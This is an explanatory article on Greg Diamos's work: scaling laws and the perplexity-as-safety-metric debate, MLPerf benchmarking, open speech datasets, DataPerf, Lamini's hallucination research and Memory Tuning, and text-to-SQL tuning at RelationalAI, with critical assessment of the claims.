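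The gap between loss and ability came up again in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

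Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as evidence that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still improving. However, the data don't test the 2017 law, because the horizontal axis is the release date and a faster fall could come from more data, more compute, better algorithms or some mix of these.

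The figures are also of little use for predicting what a model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. It also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came after pretraining.

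Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 even scored lower than o3 (137 against 149) despite having a lower loss (0.876 against about 0.90), according to a Chinese summary of Anthropic's figures by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

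In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable weights whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

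Loss is also an unreliable measure when a company has a reason to manipulate it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude but worry about subtler ones, and they still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules. None of this contradicts the Baidu result, which concerned error on a fixed task and did not cover the abilities that appear as that error falls.

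### Who discovered scaling laws?

Diamos shares credit for the finding, although a speaker biography says that he "discovered Scaling Laws". Hestness is the first of the paper's nine authors, and Diamos himself credits Jesse Engel with the first striking plot. By his own account, Diamos then made the pattern the group's main question.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper and now runs Anthropic, may have noticed the pattern earlier. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article, describes a podcast in which Amodei recalled working on speech recognition at Baidu with Andrew Ng in late 2014. He said he saw the models improve as the team gave them more data, made them larger and trained them longer. This is plausible because Amodei's Deep Speech 2 paper reported a power law for speech data the following year.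 But his account covers only one application, and he was recalling it a decade later.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI cited both the 2017 and the 2019 Baidu papers, described them as perhaps the closest to their own work, and noted that the two groups disagreed about how data should grow with model size. Recent papers divide the credit in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2017 Baidu paper, then Kaplan's, as the foundation of the field, while Yan and colleagues treat the Baidu paper as early evidence and credit Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic study of scaling in language models.

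The Baidu team has a stronger claim than Kaplan and colleagues to having shown that deep learning follows the same kind of curve across several kinds of data, and to having used that curve to forecast the resources training would need. Kaplan's team added the scaling laws for transformers and for compute, which developers needed to plan large language models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice on how to use that compute. Cortes and colleagues had fitted a power law to a learning curve before any of them, in 1994.

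## What has Diamos argued about benchmarks, data and factual errors?

A scaling law can estimate how much computation a better model needs, but a company still has to find out which machine will do it fastest. Baidu's early tool for this was DeepBench, a set of small tests that time single operations inside a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. These tests are quick to run and compare hardware fairly, but they don't measure how long a whole model takes to train. In May 2018, Diamos and presenters from Google, Stanford, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, presented a more ambitious benchmark, MLPerf, at an O'Reilly conference in New York.

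### Timing whole training runs

MLPerf's training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. In the first round, for example, an image network had to classify 74.9% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which Diamos co-wrote, explains why counting examples per second instead would mislead.

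Two of their reasons concern techniques Diamos had worked on. Low-precision arithmetic speeds up every step, but the damage to accuracy may appear only after tens of passes through the data. Large batches keep more chips busy, but the image network took about 64 passes with batches of 4,000 pictures and more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which raised total computation by 30%. A machine that processed 20% more pictures per second at the larger batch size would therefore take about 8% longer to finish.

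Training time also varies by chance, because each run starts from random weights. Entrants had to run each vision test five times and every other test ten times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. Timing started when the system first accessed the data and stopped when the model reached the target. It excluded file conversion and up to 20 minutes of model setup, because these take up little of a long industrial run but could dominate a short test.

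In the closed division, all entrants train a mathematically equivalent model and may adjust only a short list of settings, so the results compare hardware and software. The open division keeps the data set and quality measure but lets entrants change the model and training method. During the review before publication, entrants may copy a competitor's settings and resubmit, which reduces the advantage of companies that can afford more tuning.

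In the six months between the first two rounds, the best results on 16 chips became 1.3 times faster on average, even though the hardware was the same and some quality targets were higher. Mattson and colleagues attribute much of this speedup to better software and some of it to rule changes. Over the same period, the number of chips used for the fastest overall results rose by a factor of 5.5 on average. A record time can therefore depend as much on the size of a company's cluster as on the quality of its chips.

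An obvious objection to MLPerf is that it is expensive to run. *AIBench Training* (2020), which presents a rival suite, puts one run of MLPerf's seven tests at more than 355 hours, and five runs at more than 74 days. Mattson and colleagues had already explained why they didn't shorten the tests by lowering the targets. Results vary more early in training, and a short test would miss shortcuts that hurt accuracy later. They also kept the suite to seven tests and let entrants choose which to run. None of this makes the tests affordable for a small laboratory, though the rival suite is slow too, at 45.5 days for five runs of its 19 tests.

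MLPerf is now part of MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that Diamos helped found. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) added two tests to the training suite and reported record participation. NVIDIA completed a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. That is about 276 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train such a model from scratch.

The November round included reinforcement learning after pretraining. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, writes on NVIDIA's blog that the company won every test. It was also the only company with results on every test. Google (2026) published ten results, on its own chips and on NVIDIA's. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that NVIDIA's entries used up to 10,240 GPUs. Few organizations can compete at that scale, although NVIDIA's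 fastest June time for a recommendation model used only 64 GPUs.

### Building data sets like software

Diamos also chaired MLCommons's work on data sets. *The People's Speech* (Galvez, Diamos and colleagues, 2021) reports that Baidu had tried in 2018 to publish a data set of its own, the English recordings used for Deep Speech. These were about 12,000 hours read aloud by 9,600 people. Baidu's lawyers found that the agreement with the speakers allowed the company to use the recordings but not to release them. Asking thousands of crowdworkers for new permission wasn't practical, so the data stayed private.

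By 2021 Diamos was leading "transformation engineering" at Landing AI, Andrew Ng's company. In *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021), Reddi, Diamos and colleagues argued that people still built data sets by hand, much as programmers worked before compilers and shared libraries. They wanted open data sets and open tools for making them. They took ImageNet as their example, whose creators labelled about 10 million pictures for under $40,000. ImageNet's creators searched the web for candidate pictures, paid people a few cents to check hundreds at once, and used algorithms to direct that labor to the most promising ones.

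To show the demand for open data sets, Reddi and colleagues checked nearly 2,000 papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found that 78.3% used them. This is good evidence that researchers at these companies rely on open data for the results they publish. It doesn't show what the companies train their products on, and researchers may choose open data sets mainly so that others can compare results.

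**The People's Speech** is a data set of roughly 30,000 hours of mostly American English, free for commercial use. Galvez and colleagues started with 52,500 hours of audio from the Internet Archive that already had transcripts and suitable licences, more than half of it US government recordings. The transcripts weren't ready for training because their timings were imprecise and some were translations or speaking notes. The team ran a speech recognizer over the audio to get a rough transcript with a time for every word, and cut it into pieces of about 15 seconds. Software then searched the original transcript for the passage matching each piece, a process known as forced alignment. The team threw out any piece whose two versions differed by more than 50% of their characters.

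The alignment took about three days and cost an estimated $3,000. The team estimated that manual transcription would cost $5 million for 100,000 hours, and at that rate transcribing the same audio by hand would have cost about $2.6 million. About 3,100 hours carry a licence that requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms, so the team offers them separately from the other 27,700.

The low price led to many poor transcripts. A professional transcriber checked 100 random clips and found 34 perfect transcripts and 22 with error rates of up to 8%, about what people manage on spontaneous speech. The other 44 were worse, often because the alignment had cut off or added words at the ends. Galvez and colleagues also couldn't make a test set, since they had no way to keep the same speaker from appearing in both the training and test data. Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Loquacious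 Set*, later listed the People's Speech among several data sets with problems such as unreliable transcripts, restrictive licences or no test set. The licence complaint doesn't apply to the People's Speech, but Galvez and colleagues had reported the other two problems themselves.

A Conformer network trained on 20,000 of the better hours got 9.98% of words wrong on clean audiobooks and 26.91% on harder ones. Those error rates are more than five times those of the original Conformer, which trained on only about 1,000 hours, all of similar audiobooks. Some of the gap must come from the different kind of speech, and some probably comes from bad transcripts. The Baidu scaling curves don't cover such a change in the kind of data.

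(In early 2021, Reddi and colleagues had announced 87,000 hours for the project, at a cost of under $20,000. Their methods included having a speech synthesizer read computer-generated text, whereas the 30,000 hours are aligned recordings.)

**The Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus.** Existing speech data was also heavily English, according to the makers' article in The Gradient, *New Datasets to Democratize Speech Recognition Technology*. In *Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus*, Mazumder, Chitlangia and colleagues used forced alignment to cut single words out of Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. This produced 23.4 million one-second clips in 50 languages, over 6,000 hours in total, under a licence that permits commercial use with attribution. The clips can be used to train a device to respond to a spoken command. Coverage is uneven, with 1,957 hours of English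 and less than 10 hours for each of 26 languages.

### Scoring the data instead of the model

In most machine learning contests, participants try to build a better model for a fixed data set. DataPerf, another MLCommons project that Diamos worked on, instead has them improve the data while the model and its training settings stay fixed. According to *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022), the first five tests covered choosing training examples for speech, choosing them for images, finding faulty data, deciding which data to buy, and writing prompts for image generators.

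In the speech test, entrants write a program that picks at most 25 or 60 clips from the spoken-words corpus. The organizers train a fixed set of simple classifiers on those clips and score them on recordings entrants have agreed not to inspect. The choice of clips can matter, as results from two baseline programs show. In English, classifiers trained on 25 clips chosen by a method that removes outliers scored 0.49 (where 1 is perfect), while those trained on 60 clips chosen by a cruder search scored 0.41. But in Portuguese and Indonesian, the classifiers trained on 60 clips did better.

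An earlier trial contest used handwritten Roman numerals. Entrants raised a fixed network's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% by changing only the data, which cut its error by 60%. People scored 90.2%. With the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured for images, the same cut would take about 20 times as much ordinary data, although an exponent from ImageNet may not apply to a small set of numerals. Entrants could also add and alter images up to a size limit, so cleaning doesn't account for the whole gain. The organizers had expected entrants to win by fixing wrong labels, but automatically selecting and altering images worked best.

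### Why a good average can hide a wrong fact

Diamos co-founded Lamini with Sharon Zhou, who had taught computer science at Stanford. The company sold software that let businesses adapt language models to their own data. These businesses often need exact facts, such as a product code or a price, but language models tend to make them up, an error known as hallucination.

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024), a Lamini paper that Diamos co-wrote, traces factual errors to cross-entropy, the measure that scaling laws predict. Cross-entropy averages over every token, and most tokens aren't facts. Suppose a 1,000-token catalog has an average loss of 1.75 (roughly the paper's figure for Llama 2) and contains one price. If the model goes from giving the right price a 10% probability to being certain of it, the loss on that token falls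 from 2.3 to 0, but the average falls only to about 1.748. Two models with nearly the same average loss can therefore differ greatly in how often they give a customer the right price.

Exact strings are especially hard to reproduce. If a model samples from its probabilities and gives each correct character a 99% probability, it has a 72% chance of producing a 32-character code without a mistake. Developers usually train on each text about once, which lowers average loss efficiently but is often too little for the model to learn a rare fact. A model that always picks its most probable token can reproduce an exact string without reaching zero loss, as long as it ranks each correct token first.

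The experiments tested whether a model could memorize facts without losing its other abilities. Li and colleagues took some questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and replaced the answers with random 32-character strings. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on these questions for 100 passes, freezing its original weights and training only small added matrices. The training loss fell to nearly zero, much as it did with the true answers, and answers to questions outside the training set mostly stayed the same. The team also tested a Mistral model and a second set of questions. They reported that models scored about the same on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, whether they recalled none or all of the random strings.

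The paper includes six sample answers but not the exam scores, so it is hard to judge how small the side effects were. The samples also show a limit of the method, since memorizing some facts did not stop the models from inventing others. Both the model trained on random strings and the one trained on true answers wrongly said that men and women have different numbers of ribs.

Li and colleagues go further and say that their result rules out missing or outdated data as a sufficient explanation of hallucinations, but this doesn't follow. They point out that a model can't know a random product code that never appeared in its training data, and extra passes over the other data won't help. The experiments do support the more modest result they describe in their discussion of related work, that additional training can remove specific errors chosen in advance.

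### Memory Tuning

Li and colleagues estimate that training a whole 400-billion-parameter model for 100 passes would take three months on 350,000 AMD GPUs and cost $68 million for electricity alone. They give the computation as 3.43 × 10^24 operations, which must be a mistake. Training at the Chinchilla ratio for 100 passes would take about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, over 500 times more, which fits the three months.

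Lamini's cheaper method, Memory Tuning, adds a large index of small trainable parts, called memory experts, to an existing model. It works roughly like this:

1. During an ordinary pass over the data, the model learns which experts to select for each question, for example 32 out of a million.
2. The software freezes the original model and the selection mechanism, so that a question keeps leading to the same experts.
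3. It trains only those experts on the fact until the loss is close to zero.

To answer a question, the system loads only the selected experts, so a large store of facts adds little to the response time. In the random-string test, this design reached nearly zero loss about as fast as the ordinary Llama 3 setup while updating far fewer parameters.

That experiment shows that the experts can store strings. The company gives less evidence for its other claims. Li and colleagues say that their model, Lamini-1, can reach record factual recall after an hour of training on eight GPUs, but they give no table comparing it with other systems. They also argue from theory that 2 billion added parameters could hold at least a billion facts. They don't report how often the model still retrieves a stored fact when a customer words the question differently, which matters a good deal for a business product.

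### From Lamini to RelationalAI

In 2024, the year Diamos left, Lamini raised $25 million from investors including AMD's venture arm and Andrew Ng. In 2025, AMD hired Zhou and several other Lamini employees. An AMD spokesperson told CRN that the hiring was not an acquisition, and neither Zhou nor AMD said what it meant for Lamini. Diamos had worked on running language models on AMD's GPUs during his time at the company.

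Diamos is now a distinguished engineer at RelationalAI and the architect of ScalarLM, according to a Mobile World Congress biography. ScalarLM is open-source software for training and running language models on NVIDIA or AMD GPUs. *Introducing Superalignment for Relational Databases* (Diamos and Farooqui, October 2025) describes using it to turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In the title, "superalignment" means tuning a model to a particular database. AI safety researchers use the word for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

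A large model first tries many queries on the database and selects the best ones. A smaller model then trains on those attempts, using adapters that extend Lamini's memory experts. For one difficult question, the search tried more than 180 queries and took over 15 hours. The tuned model could then produce the answer in seconds.

Diamos and Farooqui report 64.35% on one version of the Spider 2.0 benchmark, against 61.24% for the next best entry at the time. On BIRD-SQL, another benchmark, their method raised a Llama model from 56.68% to 93.40%, while the best other entry had 76.14%. They call this superhuman, but acknowledge in a footnote that the human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD-SQL's test set and theirs from its development set, for which BIRD-SQL publishes no human score. They add that most systems do better on the test set, so theirs might too, but a lead of 0.44 points across two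 different sets of questions can't establish that it beats humans. The method also trains on searches of the benchmarks' own databases, and in at least one case on the answer to a benchmark question. Such training may be what a company wants for its own database, but it makes the scores a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one.

The post ends with a much larger claim, that predictable scaling offers "a straight shot to superhuman intelligence". It cites as evidence that accuracy on database questions rises as the system tries more candidate queries. Diamos had sounded similarly confident in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a version of the podcast interview about his childhood and the Baidu work. He called the scaling result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and expected models to keep improving, perhaps beyond human abilities, as long as developers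 could supply more data and computation.

In the same interview he described computing as a way to give people "magical abilities, like superpowers", and said he would like everyone to have them. He took no position on AI risk or governance in that interview, the Lamini paper or the 2025 post.
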